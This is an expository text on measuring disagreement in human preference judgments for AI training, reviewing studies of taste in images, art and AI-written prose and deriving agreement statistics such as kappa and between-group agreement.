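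About 45 people, the "Symmetry-Island" group, liked symmetrical images whether simple or complex, and most disliked images that were both simple and asymmetrical. The other 25 or so, the "Simplicity-Island" group, liked simple images whether symmetrical or not, and most disliked images that were both complex and symmetrical.

Both groups therefore liked simple, symmetrical images. If a developer paired one of these with some other image, members of the two groups would often make the same choice. They would tend to disagree when choosing between a simple, asymmetrical image and a complex, symmetrical one, because each group strongly disliked a different one. The two groups can therefore look like one audience or two opposed ones, depending on which pairs they see.

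Mather and colleagues checked whether preferences were stable by comparing answers from the first and fifth rounds. The probability that a person's answers fell in the same region of the results both times was 0.78 for the Symmetry-Island and 0.92 for the Simplicity-Island. For people outside the islands, the probability of being outside them both times was only 0.25, so many of them may have had unsettled preferences rather than a third kind of taste. Because the whole test took about 40 minutes on average, it shows that people in the islands were consistent during one sitting, but not that their tastes last for months.

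Of the people with below-average exposure to art, 77% belonged to an island, compared with 46% of those with above-average exposure. The difference was clearest for abstract art. The researchers suggest that seeing more art makes taste more individual, though people with unusual tastes may also seek out more art. Exposure did not predict which island a person belonged to, but gender did, with men more often in the Symmetry-Island and women more often in the Simplicity-Island.

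Education, one of the more reliable predictors in the music surveys, had no significant effect here, and neither did personality or training in art. The experiment had only 106 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers also tested many traits, which raises the risk that one appeared to matter by chance, so the results for art exposure and gender need replication.

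### How much of taste is shared

These experiments found groups with opposite preferences but did not measure how much of their taste people share. Researchers can estimate that share by asking the same people to rate the same items twice, which separates stable differences in taste from random error.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, and to do so again a week later. Half of them rated according to their own taste. For this half, the variation in ratings had the following sources:

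| Source of variation | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste: some items are more popular than others | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste: a person likes particular items more or less than others do | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Some people give higher ratings in general | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Random error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

The small remainder came from differences between the two sessions. To get the private share of taste, the researchers divided private taste by the sum of private and shared taste:

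$$\text{private share} = \frac{V_{\text{private}}}{V_{\text{private}} + V_{\text{shared}}}$$

This gives private taste a share of 74% for paintings and 36% for faces. If differences in how generously people rate overall also count as private taste, the shares are 79% and 44%. Leder and colleagues summarise the results as about 75% and 40%.

Applying the earlier Goodreads conversion to these figures gives rough estimates for pairwise comparisons. Two of the women would choose the same painting from a pair about 56% of the time, and the same face about 67% of the time. A woman who compared two paintings again a week later would repeat her choice about 76% of the time. Much of the disagreement about paintings would therefore remain even if a developer removed all random error.

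The other half of the women rated the items as they thought other people would, which reduced the private share to 68% for paintings and 27% for faces. The women still disagreed because they either could not set their own taste aside or had different ideas of what others like. Developers sometimes similarly ask annotators to judge on behalf of a general audience.

Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, note that studies of this kind usually attribute at least half of the variation in aesthetic judgments to individual taste. That share can be just as large when everyone's taste is unrelated to everyone else's, so it does not mean that people form opposed groups. Leder's participants were also similar in age, sex and education, so the results can't be used to compare different audiences.

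Pombo and colleagues also showed that an average rating can hide a split in opinion. They collected more than 360 pictures that people had suggested as examples of disputed or undisputed beauty, and picked eight with average ratings of about 3.5 to 4 out of 7. Ratings of four pictures, including a bookshop and a farm, clustered around the middle. Ratings of the other four (a bull terrier, tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef) peaked at both ends of the scale. A curve with two peaks fitted the ratings better than a curve with one peak for the terrier, the tacos and the painting, and equally well for the reef.

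The researchers chose pictures that showed this pattern, so the result shows that such pictures exist but not how common they are. It also doesn't show whether there are groups with shared tastes. For that, we would need to know whether the people who found the dog ugly also agreed with one another about other pictures.

### Expert and general readers of AI prose

Groups can also disagree about writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how expert and general readers judged human and AI prose. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from the US and UK, recruited through Prolific.

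The 28 writers also wrote the human texts. They and the AI models received the same instructions to write a scene of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, with 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the scene. Three writers did this for each of 50 authors, and the researchers paired each of the 150 scenes with an AI version of the same scene. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their makers have since released much stronger models, so the results don't show how either group would judge the best AI prose today.

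Three experts and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing who or what wrote the excerpts, and no expert judged their own work. Each judge chose the better-written excerpt, considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and explained the choice in two or three sentences. In a separate task, they chose the excerpt closer to the original author's style. The researchers excluded people who rushed or who had AI write their explanations.

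An odds ratio below 1 indicates a preference for the human text, and one above 1 indicates a preference for the AI text. For writing quality, the ratio was 0.13 among experts and 1.82 among general readers. For style, it was 0.16 among experts and 1.06 among general readers, who had no clear preference.

These numbers make the conflict look bigger than it was. Experts chose the AI text about 27% of the time. A reader who took 0.13 for the odds of that choice would conclude that they chose it 12% of the time, because odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

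The difference comes from how the researchers arranged their data. They entered each judgment twice, once in a row for the AI excerpt and once in a row for the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$, the odds in the first row are $p/(1-p)$ and the odds in the second are $(1-p)/p$. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

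The odds of choosing the AI text are therefore the square root of the reported ratio. For experts, the square root of 0.133 is 0.365, which corresponds to a probability of $0.365/1.365$, or 27%. For general readers, the square root of 1.82 is 1.35, which corresponds to 57%. The predicted probabilities that Chakrabarty and colleagues give for each model confirm this:

| AI text | Chosen by experts | Chosen by general readers |
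|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% |
| Average of the three | 27% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

For the prompted models, the two groups still leaned in opposite directions on average, but the gap between them was 30 points, smaller than the roughly 50 that the odds ratios might suggest. Most of the disagreement was over GPT-4o. General readers were evenly split over Gemini's excerpts, and the experts' preference for human text over Claude's was small enough to be due to chance.

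At the average rates, an expert and a general reader would choose the same excerpt about 47% of the time ($0.27 \times 0.57 + 0.73 \times 0.43$), slightly less than chance. For GPT-4o's excerpts alone, the figure would be 43%. This assumes that the rates were the same for every pair. If some excerpts were plainly better than the ones they were paired with, both groups probably chose them more often, which would make the real agreement higher.

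The general readers also disagreed a lot among themselves. Their kappa, an agreement score that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08 for quality, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Two general readers chose the same excerpt only about 55% of the time. They favoured AI text on average, but they hardly shared a taste for it. Some may have liked it and others disliked it, or many may have found the choice difficult. Each general reader made about nine quality judgments on average, too few to sort the readers reliably by taste.

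Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a similar average from a blind test by The New York Times, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI text. In Chakrabarty's data, a pooled figure like this would depend on how many of the judgments came from experts.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that the experts preferred human writing to prompted AI writing in 82.7% of cases, whereas the table implies 73%. The figures may differ because the companion paper counts the majority verdict on each pair, since 124 of 150 pairs is 82.7%. Counting majorities generally makes a preference look more one-sided than counting individual choices.

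### What changed after fine-tuning

In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors. They cut each author's books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained a separate model for each author to write the passage from its description. They left the passages that the test scenes were based on out of the training data. Readers then compared the new AI excerpts with the same human excerpts as before.

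After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text. GPT-4o's share of choices rose from 19% to 58% among experts, but only from 62% to 70% among general readers. Most of the conflict disappeared because the experts changed their preference. They didn't know which texts were AI-generated in either test, so they were probably reacting to features of the prompted prose that fine-tuning removed.

One scene, in the style of the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte, shows some of those features. A man emails everyone he knows to say he is gay, and is disappointed when nobody makes a fuss. The version from prompted GPT-4o compared the weeks that followed to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle" and ended by explaining what the scene meant. All three experts preferred the human version and criticised the AI text's overworked comparisons and clichés. When they compared the same human version with the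 fine-tuned model's, all three chose the AI text, two of them because of its stronger narrative voice.

Clichés account for only a small part of the change. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts tended to reject excerpts with high Pangram scores, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of that tendency for prompted text and almost none of it for fine-tuned text. Fine-tuning altered many features at once, and GPT-4o also corrected grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned excerpts. To find out which features mattered, researchers would have to change them one at a time, as the image experiments did.

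Experts agreed with one another more after fine-tuning, with a kappa of 0.67, while general readers' kappa rose only to 0.12. Two experts chose the same excerpt about 84% of the time, although experts chose the AI text only 58% of the time overall. They must often have agreed on which pairs had the better AI text and which had the worse.

Whether experts and general readers have opposite preferences therefore depends on which texts they compare. The two groups had the same overall preference on the fine-tuned excerpts, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the clear conflict over GPT-4o's prompted excerpts.

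The study can't show that training in writing caused the difference between the groups, because the experts were unusual in other ways. They were aged 25 to 35, came from a few similar writing programmes and had written the human excerpts themselves. They also earned $75 for judging ten pairs, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. Any of these could have affected their taste or how carefully they read.

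The study also can't show effects of class or education like those in the surveys of music, since even the general readers had all been to college. Readers judged quality, but they may consider one passage better written and still enjoy the other more. And a style that pleases over 450 words might become tiring in a whole novel.

### What each kind of reader values

Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed explanations by the 28 experts and 131 general readers, which give some clues about why the two groups disagreed. The general readers mostly mentioned clarity, organisation and flow, and often praised a text for being easier to follow. The experts wrote more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. An ornate comparison that a general reader finds vivid could strike an expert as a cliché, although the explanations don't prove that this happened.

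Such explanations can mislead, since people don't always know why they prefer something, and writing students learn to give reasons that sound professional. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) instead inferred what readers value from their ratings, using five existing datasets containing 1,471 stories and film synopses and judgments by 101 people. They wanted to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI writing and others find the reverse. In the studies they reviewed, AI text tended to win when ordinary readers judged it and lose when literary experts did.

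Their method had four steps:

1. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, coherence and changes in emotional tone.
2. They turned each person's ratings into pairwise preferences and calculated how the two texts in each pair differed on every feature.
3. For each person, they trained a separate model to predict the preferred text from these differences, and recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions.
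4. They grouped people for whom similar features were important.

The readers fell into two profiles. Surface-focused readers, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and richness of language, while holistic readers, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion. Marco and colleagues conclude that how good a text seems depends on how well its features match what a reader values, which would explain why earlier studies disagreed.

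But the two profiles do not show that the groups have opposed tastes, because the method measures only how important a feature is to each reader. Like Amir Goldberg's method for grouping music listeners, it could group people with opposite preferences, such as a reader who always chose longer sentences and one who always chose shorter ones.

Only 13 of the 101 people were critics or professional writers. The two kinds of reader also judged different texts, so some of the difference between their profiles may come from the texts. Business students rated one set of film synopses, for example, while critics rated another set by GPT-4 and the novelist Patricio Pron. Chakrabarty's study avoids this problem because both groups judged the same pairs, but the excerpts in each pair differed in many ways. Giving both groups pairs that differ in only one feature, such as plain and ornate versions of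 the same passage, could show directly whether that feature attracts one group and puts off the other.

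## Measuring agreement, and what "below chance" means

When two groups have judged the same pairs of passages, a developer can count how often their members chose the same passage. The simplest measure, percent agreement, is how often any two people who judged the same item gave the same answer. If five annotators split three to two over a pair of passages, there are ten ways to pick two annotators. In three of these, both chose the more popular passage, and in one, both chose the other, so agreement is 40%.

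Percent agreement is hard to compare between tasks, because people who guess agree more often when they have fewer options. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 73% of the time and the researchers in OpenAI's earlier project only 60%, but the researchers chose among four samples, where random guesses match a quarter of the time instead of half. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

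Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0.46 for the contractors and 0.47 for the researchers, so they agreed about equally well.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate $p_e$. *CATEKAPPA* (2026), which describes software for analysing agreement, gives formulas for two common ones. Cohen's kappa compares two people and takes account of each person's habits. If the first person gives answer $j$ with frequency $p_j$ and the second with frequency $q_j$, then

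$$p_e = \sum_j p_j q_j.$$

Fleiss' kappa, for three or more people, pools everyone's answers and uses the pooled frequencies for both people, so $p_e = \sum_j \bar{p}_j^{\,2}$.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two people who judged the same item, and $D_e$ is the average expected if their answers had nothing to do with the item. For a choice between two passages, disagreement is 0 or 1, and in a large dataset alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. For ratings, researchers can use the squared difference, so that 4 against 5 counts much less than 1 against 5. Alpha also works when each annotator has judged only some of the items, as is usual in preference datasets.

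If people choose between two options and pick each one half the time, all these scores equal twice the proportion of agreement, minus one. Agreement of 68% gives 0.36, and agreement of 38% gives −0.24.

### Typical scores for judgments of taste

People agree much more about whether something is a joke than about whether it is a good one. In *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had 20 Americans judge each of 10,000 short texts. Alpha was 0.74 for whether the text was meant to be funny, 0.12 for how funny it was, and 0.52 for how offensive it was. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017) reports a similar gap for tweets, with an alpha of 0.57 for whether a tweet was humorous and 0.16 for how funny it was. The 11 most active annotators agreed somewhat more, with alphas of 0.63 and 0.26.

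Professionals can disagree nearly as much. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, collected published agreement scores for many kinds of judgment. Three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes had a kappa of 0.19. Experts who applied pass-or-fail tests of craft to 48 stories had agreement scores between 0.27 and 0.39. Almost all the high scores came from trained people following a fixed list of definitions, for instance to record whether a television scene contained parody.

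*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.5 for chance-corrected agreement in evaluations of users' preferences. With two equally common answers, this means raters agree 65% to 75% of the time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.25 for preferences between AI answers, and its annotators matched the dataset's original labels only 59% of the time.

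Journals often expect a score of at least 0.6, which Wong and colleagues consider too strict for subjective tasks. A widely used scale labels scores between 0 and 0.2 "slight" agreement and everything below 0 "poor". These labels suit a researcher checking whether data are reliable, but they mislead someone studying taste. One person's choice doesn't help predict another's when the score is 0, but it is quite a good guide to what the other person will reject when the score is −0.5.

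### Agreement between two groups

Take one pair of passages. Let $p_A$ be the share of group A that chooses the ornate passage and $p_B$ the share of group B, and assume that people choose independently. A random member of A and a random member of B agree if both choose the ornate passage or both choose the plain one:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p_A p_B + (1 - p_A)(1 - p_B)$$

It helps to measure each share from one half. Call $p_A - \tfrac12$ the leaning of group A, and likewise for B. Multiplying out the formula gives

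$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac12 + 2\,(p_A - \tfrac12)(p_B - \tfrac12).$$

Over a whole set of pairs, between-group agreement is therefore

$$\tfrac12 + 2 \times \text{average over pairs of } (p_A - \tfrac12)(p_B - \tfrac12).$$

Members of a group don't have to be alike, because the formula uses only the group's overall share. It also doesn't matter which passage we count, because counting choices of the plain passage instead would change the sign of both leanings and leave their product the same.

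The product is positive when the groups lean the same way, negative when they lean in opposite ways, and zero when either group is evenly split. Between-group agreement is therefore below 50% only if the groups lean in opposite ways on some pairs strongly enough to outweigh any pairs on which they lean the same way.

Random error can't by itself push expected agreement below 50%. Suppose everyone guesses on a fraction $e$ of the pairs. Each group's leaning shrinks to $1 - e$ of its former size, so the product of the two leanings shrinks to $(1-e)^2$ of its former size and keeps its sign. If agreement would be 38% without guessing, and people guess one time in five, it rises to 42.3%. More guessing brings it closer to 50% but never past it. A small sample can fall below 50% by luck, and some faults in the data can also lower agreement. But if the figure stays below 50% as independent judgments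 accumulate, and the data don't have such faults, the groups must lean in opposite directions on some of the pairs.

Two members of the same large group have the same $p$ in the formula, so the product becomes a square. Within-group agreement therefore can't fall below 50% except through sampling error.

### The plain and ornate passages again

Groups A and B pick the ornate passage 80% and 30% of the time, so their leanings are +0.3 and −0.2, which gives the following agreement:

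| Two people chosen at random | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both from group A | $\tfrac12 + 2 \times 0.3^2$ | 68% |
| Both from group B | $\tfrac12 + 2 \times 0.2^2$ | 58% |
| One from each group | $\tfrac12 - 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.2$ | 38% |
| Anyone, if the groups are equally large | $\tfrac14 \times 68\% + \tfrac14 \times 58\% + \tfrac12 \times 38\%$ | 50.5% |

A developer who calculated only overall agreement would see 50.5% and might throw the data away as noise. Overall agreement would also be 50.5% if everyone had the same slight preference and picked the ornate passage 55% of the time. Even if everyone in A always chose the ornate passage and everyone in B always chose the plain one, overall agreement would be 50%.

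Unequal group sizes can also hide the conflict. If 80% of the annotators belonged to group A, overall agreement would be 58%, which looks like a weak but shared taste.

The developer also has to assign people to roughly the right groups. In the earlier example, sorting annotators by education produced groups that picked the ornate passage 60.5% and 49.5% of the time. Agreement between those groups would be 49.9%, so the opposition would be practically invisible.

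In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measure agreement within and between groups for judgments of chatbot safety and offensive posts. To see whether a result could be luck, they repeatedly shuffle the annotators' demographic profiles and count how often the shuffled groups give a more extreme score. They then divide within-group agreement by between-group agreement. A ratio of 1 means group membership makes little difference, and a ratio below 1 means people agree more with outsiders than with their own group.

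This interpretation fails for opposed groups if the scores are corrected for chance. For group A the ratio would be $0.36 / (-0.24) = -1.5$, which is below 1, although its members agree far more with one another than with group B. A developer can avoid the problem by subtracting the scores instead of dividing them.

Wong and colleagues use a score called cross-kappa for agreement between two groups. They also correct it for disagreement within the groups:

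$$\text{normalized cross-kappa} = \frac{\text{cross-kappa}}{\sqrt{\kappa_A}\,\sqrt{\kappa_B}}$$

In the example this is $-0.24 / (0.6 \times 0.4) = -1$. The raw score looks modest because people within each group often disagree, but the groups' leanings are exactly opposed. Opposed groups can have large negative cross-kappa scores however much data there is. Wong and colleagues write that cross-kappa lies between 0 and 1 in theory and drops slightly below 0 only in small samples, but this is true only of groups with similar or unrelated tastes.

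### Why the overall average stays near zero

Two people can disagree about every pair, but when three people choose between two options, at least two of them must make the same choice. Adding more people creates more of these unavoidable matches, which limit how low average agreement can go.

To find the limit, write each of $R$ annotators' choices on one pair as $x_i = +1$ or $-1$. The product $x_i x_j$ is 1 if two people agree and −1 if they don't, so its average over all sets of two people is twice the percent agreement minus one. This is also kappa when chance agreement is 50%. Because a square is never negative,

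$$(x_1 + \dots + x_R)^2 = R + 2\sum_{i<j} x_i x_j \geq 0.$$

There are $R(R-1)/2$ ways to pick two people. Dividing by that number shows that the average product is at least

$$-\frac{1}{R-1}.$$

This holds for every pair of passages, so it also holds for the average over a dataset. For five people the limit is −0.25, but they can't reach it because they can't split evenly. Their lowest possible score is −0.2, from the three-to-two split that gave 40% agreement. For a hundred people the limit is about −0.01, which corresponds to 49.5% agreement.

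Statisticians know the same limit from correlations. *Graph-Based Correlation Matrix Generation* (2026) gives it for variables that are all equally correlated, and *Likelihood Geometry of Correlation Models* (2020) derives it from a standard result about matrices. But it is easy to overlook in work on annotation. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the range of Fleiss' kappa as −1 to 1, although −1 is possible only with two annotators. A developer who expected that range might ignore a score of −0.01 from a hundred annotators, although that is about the lowest score a hundred annotators can get.

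Clearly negative averages therefore appear only when few people judge each item. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score AI-generated product ideas and found alphas as low as −0.28 for technical validity in materials chemistry. Only four experts covered that field, and forty experts with equally conflicting standards could not have produced an alpha that low.

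Developers should therefore compare pairs of groups or, if they don't know the groups, pairs of people. A hundred annotators form 4,950 pairs, and each pair's score can be anywhere from −1 to 1. If the plain and ornate groups in the example had 50 people each, 2,500 pairs would have one member from each group and agree about 38% of the time. The other 2,450 pairs would have both members from the same group and agree 68% or 58% of the time, depending on the group. The rates for individual pairs would vary around these figures, and would vary widely if the two people had judged few passages in common.

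### How coding changes the baseline

Before calculating kappa, a developer has to decide whether to record each person's choice by position (left or right passage) or by style (plain or ornate). Percent agreement is the same either way, because two people who saw the same layout and chose the same side also chose the same style. Kappa can differ a lot, because chance agreement depends on how often people give each answer.

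Since the order is random, both groups choose the left passage half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, and Cohen's kappa between the groups is

$$\frac{0.38 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = -0.24.$$

If the developer records styles instead, group A answers "ornate" 80% of the time and group B 30% of the time. Chance agreement is then $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 38\%$, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The correction for chance treats each group's taste for or against ornament as a habit and removes it. Within group A, two members agree 68% of the time, but chance agreement is now also 68%, so kappa is also 0 despite their shared liking for ornament.

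The second kappa is still useful for testing whether people agree about which ornate passages are better than their plain versions and which are worse. It would be positive if they did. In this example they don't, because the rates are the same for every pair.

Krippendorff's alpha gives a third result. It pools the two groups' answers before estimating chance. With equal numbers from each group, the pooled rate for "ornate" is 55%, so the expected disagreement is 49.5%. The observed disagreement between the groups is 62%, which makes alpha about −0.25. A developer who recorded styles could therefore report no relationship or a clearly negative one, depending on which formula the software used.

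Labels unrelated to the content are safest for detecting opposed tastes. Left and right work if everyone saw a given pair in the same order. If the software shuffled the order separately for each person, the developer can toss a coin once per pair to decide which passage is "1" and which is "2", then record everyone's choices under those labels. Reporting percent agreement next to kappa also lets readers check the baseline.

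The choice of labels can also make agreement look better than it is. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, had three people choose the funnier of two AI-generated jokes in 90 pairs. Alpha was between 0.33 and 0.45 for each two of them, calculated from the name of the model that wrote the winning joke. The project compared nine models. If alpha treated their names as nine equally common answers, expected agreement would be about 11%. But only two models appear in any one pair, so people choosing at random would still agree half the time and get an alpha of

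$$\frac{0.50 - 0.11}{1 - 0.11} \approx 0.44.$$

By that calculation, the three people agreed no more often than they would by chance. If alpha was instead calculated for two possible answers with a 50% baseline, the same scores would mean that they agreed 67% to 72% of the time. Ajayi and Mitra may well have used the second method, since they report an alpha of 0.658 for two AI judges who agreed 82.9% of the time, which fits a 50% baseline. Confirming this would require the percent agreement for the human judges.

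### When preferences vary from pair to pair

Real passages differ in quality as well as style, so a group's leaning changes from one pair to the next. This matters for the earlier estimate that expert and general readers of AI prose would agree about 47% of the time, because it used only each group's average rate of choosing the AI text, which gives leanings of −0.23 and +0.07. If those rates vary from pair to pair, the average product of the leanings has a second part:

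$$\text{average product} = \text{product of the averages} + r\, s_A\, s_B$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two groups' rates across pairs, and $r$ is the correlation between those rates. The correlation is positive if experts and general readers liked the same AI excerpts best.

Each group's kappa gives a rough estimate of its spread. The experts' kappa of 0.41 implies that their rate of choosing the AI text varied by about 28 points from pair to pair, and the general readers' kappa of 0.08 implies about 14 points. A correlation of 0.4 would then raise agreement between the groups to 50%, while a correlation of −0.4 would lower it to about 44%. A researcher would have to compare the two groups' choices pair by pair to find out which is closer to the truth.

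## Telling opposed communities from noise and faulty data

Suppose a developer finds that members of groups A and B chose the same passage only 38% of the time. If the data are sound, the formula for between-group agreement implies that the groups lean in opposite directions on some pairs. To conclude that they are opposed taste communities, the developer needs five premises:

1. Agreement would stay below 50% if the groups made many more comparisons.
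2. People who ignored the passages would agree half the time.
3. Annotators chose independently, and nobody selected the pairs by looking at their choices.
4. Everyone answered the same question, and a recorded choice means the same thing for everyone.
5. The groups' preferences last, and they carry over to new passages.

Premises 1 to 4 show only that the groups preferred opposite things in these pairs. Premise 5 matters because a reward model has to score passages that nobody has judged.

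Agreement within the groups gives a quick check on the data. Two groups can't lean in opposite directions unless each of them leans in some direction, so low agreement between groups requires high agreement inside them. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the rates of agreement within the groups and $V$ is the rate between them, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$(W_A - \tfrac12)(W_B - \tfrac12) \geq (\tfrac12 - V)^2.$$

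In the example, both sides equal 0.0144 because the groups' leanings are exactly opposed. If a developer instead measured 38% between the groups and 52% within each, the left side would be only 0.0004. No preferences could produce those figures in a large sample of independent choices, so the developer should look for a fault, starting with how the pairs were selected.

### Faults that look like opposed tastes

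*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random from systematic variation. Only systematic variation can push agreement below 50%, except by chance in a small sample.

When a developer searches for annotators with opposite tastes, some pairs will look opposed by chance. If two people guess on 20 comparisons, there is about a 6% chance that they agree on six or fewer. But 100 annotators form 4,950 pairs of people, and about 285 of those would agree that rarely even if everyone guessed. With 100 comparisons each, the expected number of pairs who agree 30% of the time or less falls to 0.2. For groups that the developer defined in advance, Prabhakaran's shuffling test shows whether chance is a plausible explanation. Groups formed from the annotators' choices need to be tested on new comparisons.

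A reversed scale can also make groups with the same taste look opposed. Some people may read 1 as the best mark when the developer meant it as the worst, or software may record the rejected passage as the chosen one. If this happens to a fraction $q$ of one group's choices, the group's recorded leaning is its true leaning multiplied by $1 - 2q$. Suppose both groups choose the ornate passage 80% of the time and so agree on 68% of comparisons. Reversing a fifth of group B's choices lowers agreement to about 61%, and reversing all of them lowers it to 32%. To make the groups look opposed, the fault has to affect more than half of one group's choices, which could happen if that group used a different website or a translated form. The developer can check for this by including pairs in which one passage is garbled. People who love ornament and people who hate it should both reject the garbled passage,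 but a reversed scale would record it as their choice.

A habit of clicking on one side has a similar effect when everyone sees the same layout. If one person clicks left 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and neither reads the passages, they agree on 42% of comparisons. Showing some pairs again with the sides swapped reveals the habit, because someone who prefers a passage will still choose it after it changes sides. Shuffling the order separately for each annotator prevents the problem, since two people's side habits then produce 50% agreement.

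Selecting contentious pairs of outputs lowers agreement even if everyone guesses. If four people guess on many pairs and the developer discards those on which all four agree, about one pair in eight is removed, and the average agreement between any two people drops from 50% to 43%. To test whether the opposition is real, the developer can have new annotators from the same groups judge the remaining pairs. Guessers would agree about half the time. If the new annotators also disagree more often than chance, the opposition is real, but only a random sample of outputs can show how often it arises.

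### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, selected contentious pairs to study why annotators disagree about chatbot answers. They used two datasets with 22,000 pairs in total: MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each pair, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. They kept pairs on which annotators preferred different answers, unless everyone's preference was slight. This left 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Across the full datasets, annotators agreed more than they would by chance, with weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39.

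The researchers studied 100 contentious pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, often giving one pair several causes. Four of the causes concern an AI's refusal to answer. The others were as follows:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
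| An unclear prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects annotators' individual preferences rather than their mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers. If one answer is long and the other short, a split vote could mean that some annotators like detail and others don't, or that everyone found the choice difficult. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to check whether the same people chose the longer answer each time.

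Still, the table identifies the most likely confounders in a study of taste. Ornate prose, for example, tends to be longer than plain prose. If the ornate version were longer in all 40 pairs of passages, the two groups might differ only in whether they prefer long or short answers, which is a real preference but much narrower than a taste in prose. To test for this, a developer can make the ornate version longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. If group A cares only about length, it will choose the ornate passage 80% of the time when it is longer and 20% of the time when it is shorter.

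### Different questions and missing preferences

Annotators can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeating the question does not reveal this, because each annotator may interpret it the same way every time. The researchers recommend interviewing annotators, or comparing statistically how different groups respond to the same items.

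An experiment with the plain and ornate passages could show whether groups A and B have different tastes or just interpret the question differently. The developer randomly picks half of each group to say which passage they would rather go on reading, and asks the other half which is better written. If the groups disagree about which passage is "better" but agree on both narrower questions, they probably interpreted "better" differently. The developer should then rewrite the question before treating the groups as two audiences.

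Sometimes a rater has no preference to measure. Survey researchers call an answer given without an opinion a "non-attitude". Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In 683 cases, the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of these the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

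Of the 44 inconsistent cases in which the two exchanges were identical, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, and only one as a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. People build constructed preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, someone might rate a neutral answer about a celebrity highly when thinking about fairness and poorly when thinking about evasiveness.

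These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings, since the researchers started from those. The classification depended on whether the exchange gave people anything to have a preference about, so the finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes follows largely from the definition.

Inconsistent ratings are harder to dismiss, and wording can cause them too. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, 17% of their ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. People with no preference may choose based on wording, length or which side of the screen a response is on, and if two groups rely on different cues, their answers can look like opposed tastes. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people and has to repeat some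 questions.

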